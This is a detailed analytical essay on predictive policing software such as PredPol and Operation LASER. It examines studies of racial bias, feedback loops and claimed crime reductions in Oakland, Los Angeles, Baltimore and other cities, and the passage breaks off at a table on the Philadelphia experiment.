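Critics later called the problem "tech-washing", meaning that a computer makes a biased practice look neutral. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers used the word in the title of a report on data-driven policing, which it promoted in *Disrupting Minority Report* (2021). A Techdirt headline that year called predictive policing "just tech-washed, old school biased policing". More than 1,400 mathematicians had made the same charge in a 2020 letter, which urged colleagues not to work with police on such software and said it was "too easy to create a 'scientific' veneer for racism".

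The charge is partly that the records carry past bias into the forecasts. Whether they do depends on the city and the crimes chosen. The charge is also that people question a computer's answer less than a person's, which would make even a modest bias harder to challenge. Robinson and Koepke thought this tendency was well documented among people without technical training.

Defenders reply that the tools should be compared with human judgement. A department without forecasting software still has to decide where to send patrols, and the officers and analysts who decide may be biased too. Moore, defending the analysis of hot spots, asked the Police Commission in 2019, "If not this, then what?" RAND cited a former colleague, Greg Ridgeway, who listed trusting expert predictions too much as a pitfall of forecasting in criminal justice. PredPol's founders compared software with analysts in Los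 Angeles and reported that the share of arrests involving minorities was about the same whichever had picked the places to patrol.

The comparison between analysts and software suggests that dropping the software would not by itself make patrols fair, but it doesn't show that the software is unbiased. If both rely on the same skewed records, their results can be equally skewed. The founders acknowledged that their findings gave no guidance on whether arrests "are themselves systemically biased". A formula is easier to check than a person only if outsiders can see what it produces, and journalists obtained PredPol's forecasts because someone had left them unsecured.

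### How PredPol's answers changed

In 2021 The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo asked PredPol, by then renamed Geolitica, about the racial and income differences in its forecasts. The company criticised their analysis for using reports "found on the internet", though it acknowledged that the reports "appeared to be generated by PredPol". MacDonald called the data incomplete and erroneous. One of his complaints was about forecasts made outside contract periods, but the journalists had already removed these and offered to share the dates they had used so that he could check. He offered them free use of the software on public crime data if they would stop using the leaked reports.

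MacDonald did not directly answer whether the disparities worried him. He said the software followed reported crime so that police could protect "the neighborhoods most at risk of victimization". The founders had found in 2018 that their algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis far more heavily than white ones, and had devised a more even but less accurate version. MacDonald said the company had not given customers the study because it was independent academic work. He said it had not changed the software because doing so would reduce protection where victimisation was highest.

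PredPol's marketing had told buyers that software without racial data could not violate civil rights. MacDonald now argued instead that unequal forecasts were justified because some neighbourhoods needed more protection. This is a more serious argument, but it requires evidence that the records show where protection is needed and that the patrols provide it.

The company also moved away from the word "predictive". In 2014 it wrote that PredPol predicted where and when a crime was most likely. By 2019 it said that, despite the name, the product "doesn't actually 'predict' crimes" and only found the places at highest risk. When the company announced its new name in 2021, it called its work "risk assessments", and MacDonald called the old name a "misnomer". RAND had asked vendors in 2013 to describe their products as identifying risks.

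PredPol advertised "only 3 data points", and its website later listed "only 5", according to the Brennan Center (2021). The change was smaller than it seems, because one of the five was an incident identifier, such as a docket number, which contains no information about who lives in a place.

Other companies dropped the label too. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, expected large technology firms to keep selling forecasts to police. "They're just not going to call it predictive policing," he told The Markup. Microsoft, Accenture and ShotSpotter distanced themselves from the term when The Markup's reporters contacted them. ShotSpotter, which supplied Baltimore's gunshot sensors, had bought HunchLab in 2018.

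## Tests for racial bias

Researchers and journalists have tested forecasting software for racial bias using simulations, arrest records from the LAPD's trials, and forecasts that PredPol left on an unsecured server, which included some for Los Angeles. Baltimore was studied only in a simulation that applied PredPol's formula to the city's crime records, although Baltimore police said they did not use PredPol. Much of this work concerns feedback loops, in which patrols produce crime records that lead the software to send patrols back to the same places.

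### How a lead of one record grows

Suppose two districts each have 10 crimes a day, but the first starts with 101 crime records and the second with 100. Every day the department sends its only patrol to the district with more records, where officers record all 10 crimes, and nobody records the crimes in the other district. After one day the count is 111 to 100, so the patrol returns to the first district. After ten days the count is 201 to 100. The first district now has about twice as many records even though both have the same amount of crime, and the error is never corrected because the patrol never visits the second district.

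Now suppose residents also report 4 of the 10 daily crimes in the district without a patrol. After ten days the count is 201 to 140. The false gap is smaller but still grows by six records a day, and in the long run 10 of every 14 records, or 71 percent, would come from the first district.

If the department kept only residents' reports, 4 a day from each district, the count after ten days would be 141 to 140. The records would stay accurate, but the patrol would still go to the first district every day because the rule sends it wherever the count is higher, even by one.

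Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a less extreme rule. They modelled the police records of two districts as an urn of red and black balls, one colour per district. Each day a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the only officer goes to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. Each district's chance of a visit is therefore proportional to its share of the records, so the officer sometimes goes to the district with fewer.

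When the two districts have the same crime rate, the final split of patrols depends on chance and on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so one district could easily end up with 90 percent of the patrols. If it starts with 101 balls for the first district and 100 for the second, the first district's final share will almost always be between about 43 and 57 percent. A long record and a random draw would therefore prevent most of the error in the first example.

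When the rates differ, however, the feedback loop sends every patrol to the district with the higher rate in the very long run. If an officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, although its fair share is only 52 percent. With rates this close, the shift would be extremely slow, and a real city's crime would change long before it finished.

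Residents' reports greatly weaken the loop in this model. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally and both match the true rates, the formula gives the 10 percent district 46.4 percent of patrols instead of its fair share of 47.6 percent. The error is larger when the districts differ more. With rates of 10 and 30 percent, the 10 percent district gets about 18 percent of patrols instead of 25 percent. Ensign and colleagues concluded that reports reduce the runaway effect but cannot remove it, and that a department can prevent it by correcting the records before the software learns from them.

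PredPol's rule in Los Angeles was closer to the first example than to the urn, because a box either made the list of 20 or did not. Chapman and colleagues (2022) simulated PredPol on invented crimes scattered evenly at random and sent police to the ten top-ranked areas. Clear hot spots had formed after 48 days, and none appeared when the team removed the feedback. They attributed the hot spots to the model, but Semsar and colleagues, who ran the Baltimore simulation, pointed out that ten areas would have received police even if every area had scored the same.

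### Skewed records in Oakland, Bogotá and elsewhere

Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights violations, ran the best-known test of what the software does with skewed records. They chose drug crime because health surveys estimate drug use without relying on the police. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) combined a national survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, California, a set of invented residents who match the city's real demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of the map.

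Estimated drug users were spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard. These two areas, both largely non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published formula on the police's drug records and counted how often it would have flagged each square during 2011. Black residents would have been targeted by police at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group. Low-income households would also have been targeted disproportionately.

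They also tested for feedback. Each day they added 20 percent to the crimes recorded in the flagged squares, assuming that officers find more crime where they spend more time, and fed the larger numbers back into the program. The predicted crime rate in flagged squares exceeded the rate elsewhere by a steadily growing margin. The 20 percent figure was also an assumption, and the test did not account for patrols deterring crime.

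PredPol replied that the study tested predictions of drug crime, which the company did not make. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company avoided drug crimes because they "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers" (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). In Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), he said that PredPol learned from crime reports, which he considered more objective than arrests. If most car thefts happened in a Black neighbourhood, he said, this showed where the victims were, not who was stealing the cars.

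Isaac answered that the Oakland data were also crime reports, including ones that had not led to an arrest. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum wrote that the argument was not specific to drugs or to PredPol, and that almost any reasonable model would have made similar predictions from the same records. She also defended using home addresses to estimate where drug crime happens, since about 65 percent of the recorded incidents involved possession and research suggests that people mostly use drugs indoors, often at home.

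Lum and Isaac showed that PredPol's formula does not correct a large skew in the records. Street dealing, which is less likely to happen near a dealer's home, may account for some of the concentration in Oakland but is unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference. Their study does not show how skewed the LAPD's records of vehicle crime were, and a car's owner has a reason to call the police that a drug user does not. MacDonald's reply was a reasonable defence of the LAPD's choice of crimes but a weaker defence of the product, since four police agencies later used PredPol to forecast drug crimes.

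Lum and Isaac's critics also noted that Oakland did not use PredPol. Andrew Ferguson, the law professor, called the study "hypothetical" for this reason, according to the researchers' response in The Appeal, *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*. Oakland had, however, set aside $75,000 for forecasting software in its 2016-17 budget.

The records can also come from policing that broke the law. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford examined 13 jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while their police were under investigation, a consent decree or a similar agreement, with detailed case studies of Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County, Arizona. They argued that records from periods of unlawful policing could be used in the forecasts, and that reforming officers' behaviour would not by itself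 correct those records.

Richardson told The Markup that police data also leave out crimes, because witnesses who distrust the police may not report gunfire and many victims of rape and domestic violence never come forward. Richardson's study examined which records were available and did not measure what any program did with them. The concern about flawed data applies strongly to Baltimore, given the Justice Department's findings there, but nobody can say whether records of unlawful arrests ever affected a forecast in the city.

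Using only victims' reports does not solve the problem if victims report at different rates. Akpinar and colleagues (2021) tested this with Bogotá, Colombia, where surveys had measured how often people in each district were victims of crime and how often they told the police. According to Semsar and colleagues, Akpinar's team generated artificial crimes to match the surveys, then deleted the share that residents of each district would not have reported. They ran a self-exciting model like PredPol's and a simple moving average on the remaining crimes. Both models predicted too few hot spots in the districts where people reported less, regardless of how much crime occurred there. The simulation included no police, so this bias arises before any feedback loop begins.

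The result does not show which neighbourhoods would lose out in Los Angeles or Baltimore. American surveys suggest that poorer victims report crime somewhat more often than richer ones, which would send extra patrols to poorer areas. In a city where poorer people call the police less, the same software would send too few patrols to their areas.

Brantingham looked at a smaller distortion, in which prejudiced officers record crimes as more or less serious than they were. In his simulations he removed or added between 2 and 20 percent of the crimes and checked how far the model's parameters moved. According to Semsar, removing crimes had a noticeable effect only when the bias was substantial, while adding them had a noticeable effect at 10 percent. "Noticeable" meant a change of more than one standard deviation, a measure of the ordinary uncertainty in the estimate. This is somewhat reassuring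 about the formula, but a smaller change could still move a box from just outside the top 20 onto the list.

### Arrests during the Los Angeles trials

PredPol's founders also had evidence from real patrols. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared the people arrested during the LAPD's randomised trials on days when the software chose the boxes with those arrested on days when an analyst did. The totals below combine the paper's figures for Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, with North Hollywood's software-day figures scaled up to match its larger number of analyst days.

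| Arrests | Analyst chose the boxes | Software chose the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole division: Black | 2,245 (41%) | 2,164 (41%) |
| Whole division: Latino | 2,470 (45%) | 2,447 (46%) |
| Whole division: White | 755 (14%) | 714 (13%) |
| Inside the boxes: Black | 82 (49%) | 182 (56%) |
| Inside the boxes: Latino | 67 (40%) | 112 (34%) |
| Inside the boxes: White | 20 (12%) | 32 (10%) |

The racial make-up of arrests was almost identical across the divisions, which is the result the company's defenders cite. But most of these arrests had nothing to do with the boxes, which covered only a tiny part of each division, so a change in the boxes could hardly have shown up in the total.

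Inside the boxes, there were far fewer arrests and the difference in racial mix was larger, but Brantingham and colleagues again found that it was not statistically significant. If the software had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 40 percent of the time, so the rise in the Black share is weak evidence of an effect. However, with only 169 arrests on analyst days, the trial was too small to reliably detect a real difference of several percentage points.

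Police made 326 arrests inside the boxes on software days and 169 on analyst days. The researchers attributed the difference to the amount of crime, since the software's boxes had 3,672 recorded crimes of all types and the analysts' had 1,699. That works out to about 9 arrests per 100 crimes in the software's boxes and 10 in the analysts'. The difference in this rate was statistically significant only in Foothill, where the software's boxes had 8.5 arrests per 100 crimes and the analysts' had 14.9.

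Dividing arrests by recorded crimes is a sensible adjustment, but heavier policing can raise both numbers together. A drug possession arrest, for example, may also add a recorded crime, so the rate can look normal even when policing has increased.

The researchers also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They thought it improbable that these had risen while arrests had not. However, the number of stops can differ greatly from the number of arrests. Under a different LAPD programme, officers made about 160 stops and ten arrests near Nipsey Hussle's shop.

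The trial's design limits the comparison further. Every division got 20 boxes a day whether an analyst or the software chose them, so the software could move patrols within a division but not from a white part of the city to a Latino one. The analyst and the software also used the same department's records, so the comparison could not reveal any skew that both had inherited from earlier policing. It could not reveal feedback either, because crimes that officers discovered on software days went into the records that analysts used the next day.

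Brantingham and Mohler were directors as well as founders of PredPol, as a note in the published version discloses. Their conclusion was narrower than the company's advertising. They wrote that the result held for forecasts of a few types of reported crime based only on place and time, and that pessimism might be warranted if a department instead used arrests, crimes that depend on officers' discretion, or personal information.

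### The leaked forecasts, and what equal patrols would mean

The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 American police agencies, using reports that journalists had found on an unsecured server. The journalists could count the forecasts but did not know what officers did with them. Los Angeles was the largest city in the analysis, with 790 days of forecasts. The Baltimore Police Department was not included.

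They counted the forecasts in each census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, because the Census Bureau had no recent data on race and income for anything smaller. They then took the 5 percent of block groups with the most forecasts and compared their residents with those of the whole jurisdiction. In 32 of the 38 places, the most-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents. In 28, the least-targeted had a higher proportion of white residents. In 27, the most-targeted had a higher proportion of households earning $45,000 or less.

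The typical relationship across a whole city was weaker than these counts suggest. On a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the median correlation between forecasts and population was -0.26 for white residents, 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and 0.27 for low-income households. Averages over a block group may hide some of the pattern, since PredPol's boxes are much smaller. The reporters found 46 mostly white block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census, and in 36 of them the forecasts fell most often on the blocks with higher shares of Black or Latino residents.

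In one majority-white block group in Northridge, Los Angeles, every forecast fell on a block whose residents were almost all Latino. The Markup reported that the Los Angeles neighbourhoods with the most forecasts were disproportionately poor and more heavily Latino than the city as a whole. Its summary for the city does not mention Black residents.

Officers' arrests probably explain little of the pattern in Los Angeles, given the LAPD's focus on vehicle crimes. The pattern could reflect more car crime in those neighbourhoods, a greater willingness to report it, or both.

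The reporters could not separate these explanations, because they had no measure of actual crime and could not check whether the forecast crimes had happened. MacDonald argued that areas got more boxes because people there reported crimes at a higher rate. The journalist Jesse Singal attacked the analysis on similar grounds in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*. He objected to concluding that the software "perpetuates" bias because it made more forecasts in Black and poor neighbourhoods.

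The objection to the headline is fair, but the analysis does establish that the forecasts fell unequally on different groups. PredPol's claim to have eliminated civil rights concerns had given buyers no reason to expect this. The analysis also found that the most-targeted areas already had higher arrest rates in all 11 jurisdictions that supplied detailed data, so PredPol was mostly directing police to places they already knew.

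The people a patrol affects are also not always those who live near the prediction box. The usual racial and income pattern did not appear in ten jurisdictions. In some of these, many forecasts fell on shopping-centre car parks in richer, whiter areas, and the analysis counted them as affecting nearby residents, not the drivers who parked there.

Mohler and Brantingham's 2018 study of Indianapolis, presented at an engineering conference, had estimated a similar inequality. If the city had used PredPol's algorithm, Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much.

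The researchers' more even version followed demographic parity, a standard under which each racial group gets the same amount of patrol per person. It was less accurate than the original, but they said it could still be more accurate than human analysts.

Parity, or equal patrols per person in each group, conflicts with the idea that fair patrols should match crime. Suppose one group has twice as many burglaries per person as another. Under parity, it would get half as many patrols per burglary. Matching patrols to burglaries would instead give its neighbourhoods twice as many patrols per person, along with any resulting stops. PredPol chose to match patrols to reported crime when it kept its original algorithm.

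### Three hundred simulated days in Baltimore

The Baltimore simulation uses both ideas of fairness to compare PredPol with ordinary hot spot maps. Semsar and colleagues, mostly based at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, published the final version in May 2026. They used more than 207,000 of the city's crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols starting on 1 January 2019.

The test used three methods. One was PredPol's self-exciting formula, applied to whole neighbourhoods. The other two were hot spot maps made with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over each past crime and adds up the bumps, so clusters of crimes form peaks. One map used the past month's crimes and the other the past year's. The one-month map is closer to how police usually make hot spot maps, while the one-year map uses about as much data as PredPol.

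Each simulated day went as follows:

1. The method forecast where crime would happen, using the records it had.
2. The simulation placed officers in neighbourhoods according to the forecast.
3. For each crime that really appeared in that day's city records, the simulation drew at random to decide whether officers detected it. One officer in the neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance, two had 75 percent and three had 87.5 percent.
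4. In half the settings, the simulation also let residents report each crime with a probability of 0.4.
5. Detected and reported crimes went into the records for the next day's forecast. The method never learned about the rest.

The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes (all types or aggravated assault only) and residents' reports (40 percent or none). They ran each of the eight resulting settings 20 times and averaged the results.

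The researchers measured accuracy as the percentage of all crimes that officers detected. They measured racial disparity as the difference between the average share of the city's officers that Black neighbourhoods received and the average share that white neighbourhoods received. A neighbourhood counted as Black if Black residents were its largest racial or ethnic group, so one with 21 Black, 20 white and 10 Latino residents would qualify.

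The second racial measure adjusted for crime. A neighbourhood with 4 percent of the crime and 6 percent of the officers has a police-to-crime ratio of 1.5, and any ratio above one counts as over-policing by this standard. The researchers compared the average ratios of Black and white neighbourhoods.

They also measured inequality among individual neighbourhoods, regardless of race, with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is zero if every neighbourhood has the same number of officers and approaches one if a single neighbourhood has them all. They calculated it for officers and for police-to-crime ratios. With 40 officers for more than 200 neighbourhoods, most neighbourhoods have none, so the coefficient is always high and is most useful for comparing methods.

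| Measure | Settings where PredPol did best, out of 8 | Worsened over time: PredPol | Worsened over time: one-month map | Worsened over time: one-year map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes detected | 7 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police share | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in police-to-crime ratio | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Inequality among neighbourhoods | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in 87.5 percent of settings and had the smallest racial gap in police share in 62.5 percent, but its neighbourhood-level inequality grew in every setting. On the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six of the eight settings. Semsar and colleagues therefore warned that PredPol might do worse than hot spot policing over a longer period.

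In further runs with different reporting rates, PredPol did only slightly better than a map of the past year's crimes on most measures. It detected about 27 percent more crimes than the one-month map but only 5 percent more than the one-year map. Its racial gaps were around 10 to 12 percent smaller than the one-year map's, and its distribution of officers among neighbourhoods was only a third of one percent less unequal.

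All three methods had feedback loops, so a department might not avoid the problem by giving up the software and going back to maps of recent crime. The one-year map was the most stable, probably because a few days of newly discovered crimes make little difference to a year of records.

### Which neighbourhoods got the extra patrols

When the researchers used all types of crime, PredPol's patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods over the 300 days in most settings. With aggravated assault alone, they shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes, the most over-policed areas were mainly white, including Mount Vernon, Canton and Brooklyn, but they also included the Black neighbourhoods of Sandtown-Winchester and Cherry Hill. With assaults alone, the frequently over-policed neighbourhoods were all Black except Downtown, which was over-policed most often.

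The crime records explain some of this. Among the neighbourhoods with the most crime before the simulation began, white neighbourhoods accounted for a much larger share of all crimes than of aggravated assaults. A department using the same program would send officers to different people depending on whether it was trying to prevent theft or shootings.

Despite the drift towards white neighbourhoods, Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. White residents were also not necessarily the people most affected by the drift. Downtown counts as white because of who lives there, but many of the people officers meet in a city centre live elsewhere, as with The Markup's car parks.

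The researchers' measure of the racial gap also shows only its size, not which group gets more patrols. If Black neighbourhoods start with more police and patrols drift towards white ones, the gap shrinks to zero and then widens in the other direction. Every apparent improvement in racial fairness in the simulation happened when one group began with more patrols and they drifted towards the other. A department that measured only the size of the gap, and stopped before it widened again, could report that its software was becoming fairer.

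Residents of different neighborhoods can also experience the same number of officers differently. Semsar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michelle Alexander, who argues that people in white communities often associate police with safety, while aggressive tactics make people in Black communities fear them. None of the measures distinguishes a patrol that deters a burglar from one that searches teenagers.

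The simulation's most serious limitation is that it treats the crimes in Baltimore's records as the crimes that really happened. If police recorded too much crime in one neighbourhood or too little in another before 2019, the simulation judged patrols against those errors. This is a large assumption because the Justice Department had found that Baltimore's police were making discriminatory stops and arrests.

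The researchers also applied a single reporting rate of 0.4, an average of national rates for different crimes, to every neighbourhood and every offence. In the Bogotá study, the whole problem came from people in some districts reporting less than people in others. The Baltimore team repeated its runs with rates of 0.2 and 0.6, again using the same rate everywhere, and found that PredPol usually kept its lead. However, which method's racial gap grew fastest depended on the rate.

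The simulation also assumed that one officer would detect half of the crimes in an entire neighbourhood, a figure the researchers chose because they had no reliable estimate of the real one. Actual patrols, like those in Foothill, come across few burglaries or car thefts, so the simulation probably exaggerates how quickly crimes discovered by officers would dominate property crime records. The model left out deterrence, so sending more officers to a neighbourhood never reduced its crime.

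Finally, the simulation scored neighbourhoods and assigned officers to them at random in proportion to the scores, as in the urn model, whereas the real PredPol listed a fixed number of small boxes. The results cannot show how Baltimore's police used forecasts, but they are a useful warning to test software on a city's own data before buying it, as Semsar and colleagues recommended.

### Why the results can differ

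The tests counted different things and compared them with different standards.

| Test | What it counted | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac, Oakland | Simulated patrols | Drug use estimated from a health survey |
| Brantingham and colleagues, Los Angeles | Real arrests | Arrests when analysts chose the boxes |
| Mohler and Brantingham, Indianapolis | Simulated patrols | Equal patrol per resident |
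| Akpinar and colleagues, Bogotá | Simulated forecasts | Artificial "true" crime |
| The Markup, 38 jurisdictions | Real forecasts | The population of each jurisdiction |
| Semsar and colleagues, Baltimore | Simulated patrols | Equal shares, and recorded crime |

Several of these findings could be true at once. In a hypothetical city, East and West have equal populations. East is mostly Black and has 60 percent of the reported car thefts, while West is mostly white. Both the software and the analysts put 75 percent of their boxes in East. A count of forecasts, like The Markup's, would show three times as many in East as in West. A comparison of arrests on software days and analyst days, as in the Los Angeles trials, would show no difference. The police-to-crime ratio would be 1.25 in East and about 0.63 in West, so East would be over-policed relative to its reported crime.

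If thefts were actually split evenly between East and West but people in West reported fewer of theirs, East's true ratio would be 1.5. No one could discover this from the police records alone.

This also explains why the results for Oakland and Baltimore differed so much. Lum and Isaac compared police records with a measure of drug use from outside the police department and found that the records were badly wrong. The Baltimore researchers had only the police records. If they had applied their method to drug crimes in Oakland, they would have taken the concentration of records in West Oakland as a real concentration of crime, and heavy patrols there would have looked roughly proportionate.

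## Tests of the effect on crime

Police in both cities adopted these programmes to reduce crime. PredPol's forecast was accurate if crimes happened inside its boxes, but it reduced crime only if officers went there and their presence prevented thefts.

Preventing crime also makes a forecast look less accurate. If a patrol car scares a burglar away from a flagged block, the forecast was right, but the records show no burglary there. Researchers can measure accuracy cleanly only on days when officers do not have the forecast, and they can measure prevention only by comparing crime when officers have the forecast and when they don't.

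### PredPol's boxes against an analyst's

Mohler and colleagues attempted both measurements in the Los Angeles trials, where a random draw each day decided whether officers received the software's boxes or an analyst's. Their 2015 paper covers 510 days in the three areas. In Southwest, the researchers also counted the crimes inside the set of boxes that officers had not received.

| Area | Target crimes inside the software's boxes | Target crimes inside the analyst's boxes |
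|---|---|---|
| Foothill, officers had the boxes | 22 of 346 (6.4%) | 11 of 347 (3.2%) |
| North Hollywood, officers had the boxes | 21 of 611 (3.4%) | 12 of 732 (1.6%) |
| Southwest, officers had the boxes | 38 of 981 (3.9%) | 21 of 936 (2.2%) |
| Southwest, officers did not have the boxes | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) |

The software's boxes contained about twice as much crime as the analysts' boxes, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. More than 90 percent of the crime fell outside each set, because 20 boxes cover so little land.

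The analysts were a weak benchmark for the software. In Southwest, a map based only on the past seven days of crime would have predicted 2.9 percent of crimes, slightly more than the analyst did. Between 8 and 19 percent of the boxes that the Los Angeles analysts chose had no target crime at any point in the trial. The software's lead was smaller in Kent, where the analyst followed known offenders instead of recent crimes. There it predicted 1.4 times as much crime as the analyst in one district and 1.7 times as much in the other.

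The paper's accuracy tests did not compare the software with a map of the past year's crimes. Such a map would probably have been harder to beat, since the software only slightly outperformed one in the Baltimore simulation. A department could still have reason to prefer the software, which saved each Los Angeles analyst one and a half to two hours of work a day.

### Where the 7.4 percent came from

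The trial's best-known result is that patrols guided by the software cut crime by 7.4 percent. Mohler and colleagues estimated this by relating each division's daily number of target crimes to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On software days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average patrol time, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had about 58. On analyst days, the reduction per minute was less than half as large and could not be distinguished from zero.

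A strength of the study is that it counted crime across the whole division, because the total would not have fallen if patrols had only pushed burglars onto nearby streets.

However, the random draw determined which map officers received, not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there between calls, so they probably had less time to do so on days with many crimes. Crime would then have been lower on days with more patrol even if the patrols prevented nothing. Mohler and colleagues recognised that incoming calls limited the officers' time, but their calculation did not remove this effect.

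Incoming calls should have distorted software days and analyst days about equally, so the difference between the two is better evidence. But that difference is statistically much weaker. Based on the paper's margins of error, chance alone would produce one that large more than 40 percent of the time.

The simplest test compares crime on days randomly assigned to the software with crime on days assigned to the analyst. Foothill had 346 target crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the software's boxes and 8.9 with the analyst's. The published totals for Southwest leave out some of the analyst's shifts, so they can't be compared in the same way.

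The software may still have prevented some crime despite these near-identical totals. If it prevented as much as the paper estimated, Foothill should have had roughly 20 fewer crimes on software days, and totals of this size often differ by more than that by chance. The patrols' effects may also have lasted into the next day, which would have lowered crime on analyst days too. The trial was too small to show that the software prevented more crime than the analysts did, though it was large enough to show that the software predicted crime better.

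The claimed reduction is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. In Southwest, the software's boxes contained 4.7 percent of crime when officers did not have them. Even if patrols had stopped all of those crimes, the division's total would have fallen by less than 5 percent. For crime to fall by 7.4 percent, patrols must also have prevented crime outside the boxes. This is possible, since other studies have found that hot spots policing can reduce crime in surrounding streets. Mohler and colleagues described an offender who sees a patrol car and lies low for several hours, but did not measure how far this effect reached.

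They estimated that using the software across the city would save $17.3 million a year, mostly in police and court costs but also in losses to victims and costs to offenders. The estimate compares software-guided patrols with no patrols in the boxes at all. The same method gives a saving of $8.2 million for the boxes chosen by analysts, so the software would save about $9 million more than the LAPD's existing practice if the difference between the two is real, which is uncertain.

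Five of the paper's seven authors were founders of or advisers to PredPol, but figures in its tables weaken its main claim. The Inspector General's office reviewed the programme in 2019 and did not find a measurable effect on crime.

### LASER in Newton

The evidence for Operation LASER came from people even closer to the programme. The federal Smart Policing Initiative (2012), which had funded LASER, published the first evaluation. Craig Uchida and Marc Swatt of JSS, the firm that helped design the programme, wrote it with four LAPD officers, three LAPD crime analysts and an academic who advised the initiative.

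An evaluation of LASER used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend in crime before a programme begins and tests whether crime departs from that trend afterwards. The monthly records for Newton covered 68 months before LASER started in September 2011 and 10 months after. The evaluation applied the same analysis to 18 other divisions, leaving out Foothill and North Hollywood because PredPol's trials had begun there.

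The evaluation found that Newton had 5.4 fewer serious violent crimes a month than expected from the earlier trend. Homicides fell by an additional 22.6 percent a month, and robberies also declined. The fall in gun crime, which LASER was meant to reduce, was not statistically significant. The evaluation nevertheless credited the programme with "sizeable reductions in gun-related crime in the target areas".

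The homicide figure needs particular care. If it means that killings fell by a further 22.6 percent every month, Newton would have had less than a tenth of the expected number after ten months. Homicides in one division are also so rare that a difference of a few deaths can produce a very large percentage change.

The paper reports that the other divisions did not show Newton's pattern, and calls this strong evidence that LASER caused the reductions. A footnote adds that four trends in those divisions did resemble Newton's, but dismisses each as a statistical artefact after examination. This may be right, but it is not obvious why the same method would produce artefacts elsewhere and a real effect in Newton.

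A second study, *Operation LASER and the Effectiveness of Hotspot Patrol* (Uchida and Swatt, 2013), looked at smaller areas. It compared gun crime in Newton's reporting districts, which are similar to police beats, with that in other divisions' districts. Gun crime fell in Newton's districts as a whole, but when the researchers split them up, the reduction appeared only where police used both the zones and the list of chronic offenders. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, in its index of policing research, the *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*, puts the additional fall in those districts at 7.2 percent a month and rates the study "moderately rigorous". It records "no evidence of effect" for the offender list alone.

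This result matters because the list, which singled out people who were not wanted for any crime, was the more intrusive half of the programme. The list covered the whole division but only some districts had zones, so the study cannot show whether the patrols would have worked just as well without the list. But it provides no evidence that the list alone reduced crime.

Comparing areas in this way can rule out a citywide trend, which matters because crime had been falling across Los Angeles for two decades. It cannot rule out changes particular to Newton, such as its new captain. The LAPD had also picked Newton partly for its high gun crime in 2011, and places chosen when crime is unusually high often improve whatever the police do. Both studies end in June 2012, so they do not cover the 15 areas that LASER later reached.

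### Independent trials in Shreveport and Philadelphia

Researchers with no stake in the software ran or evaluated trials in two other cities. RAND evaluated a 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, where the police built their own model. Each month the model estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each 400-foot square, and analysts marked the squares above 40 percent. Three districts sent officers on overtime to the marked squares, while three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crime to decide where to send theirs. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts that used the forecasts.

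The trial had only six districts, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The police also carried out the plan unevenly. Commanders skipped the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on tactics, and the hours devoted to the programme fell by more than 60 percent. During the first four months, when effort was highest, property crime in two of the forecast districts was 35 percent lower than in their comparison districts. The third forecast district, under a different command with different tactics, had no significant change.

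The early drop is encouraging for intensive patrol but weak evidence for forecasting, because the successful command used more officer hours per district, chose its officers selectively and gave them a dedicated supervisor. RAND concluded that it was unclear whether police needed a predictive map when they could use a conventional one.

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested different ways for officers to use a forecast. They randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five. In one group, officers heard about the forecast squares at roll call. A second group also had a marked police car that patrolled the squares almost exclusively, and a third had an unmarked car instead. The last group had no access to the forecasts.

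The software, HunchLab, chose three 500-foot squares per district for each eight-hour shift. The researchers tested it on property crime in the summer of 2015 and on violent crime the following winter, counting crimes in the forecast squares and the squares bordering them. None of the researchers had a financial interest in the companies that made or later bought HunchLab.

| What police did | Property crime compared with no forecasts | Violent crime compared with no forecasts |
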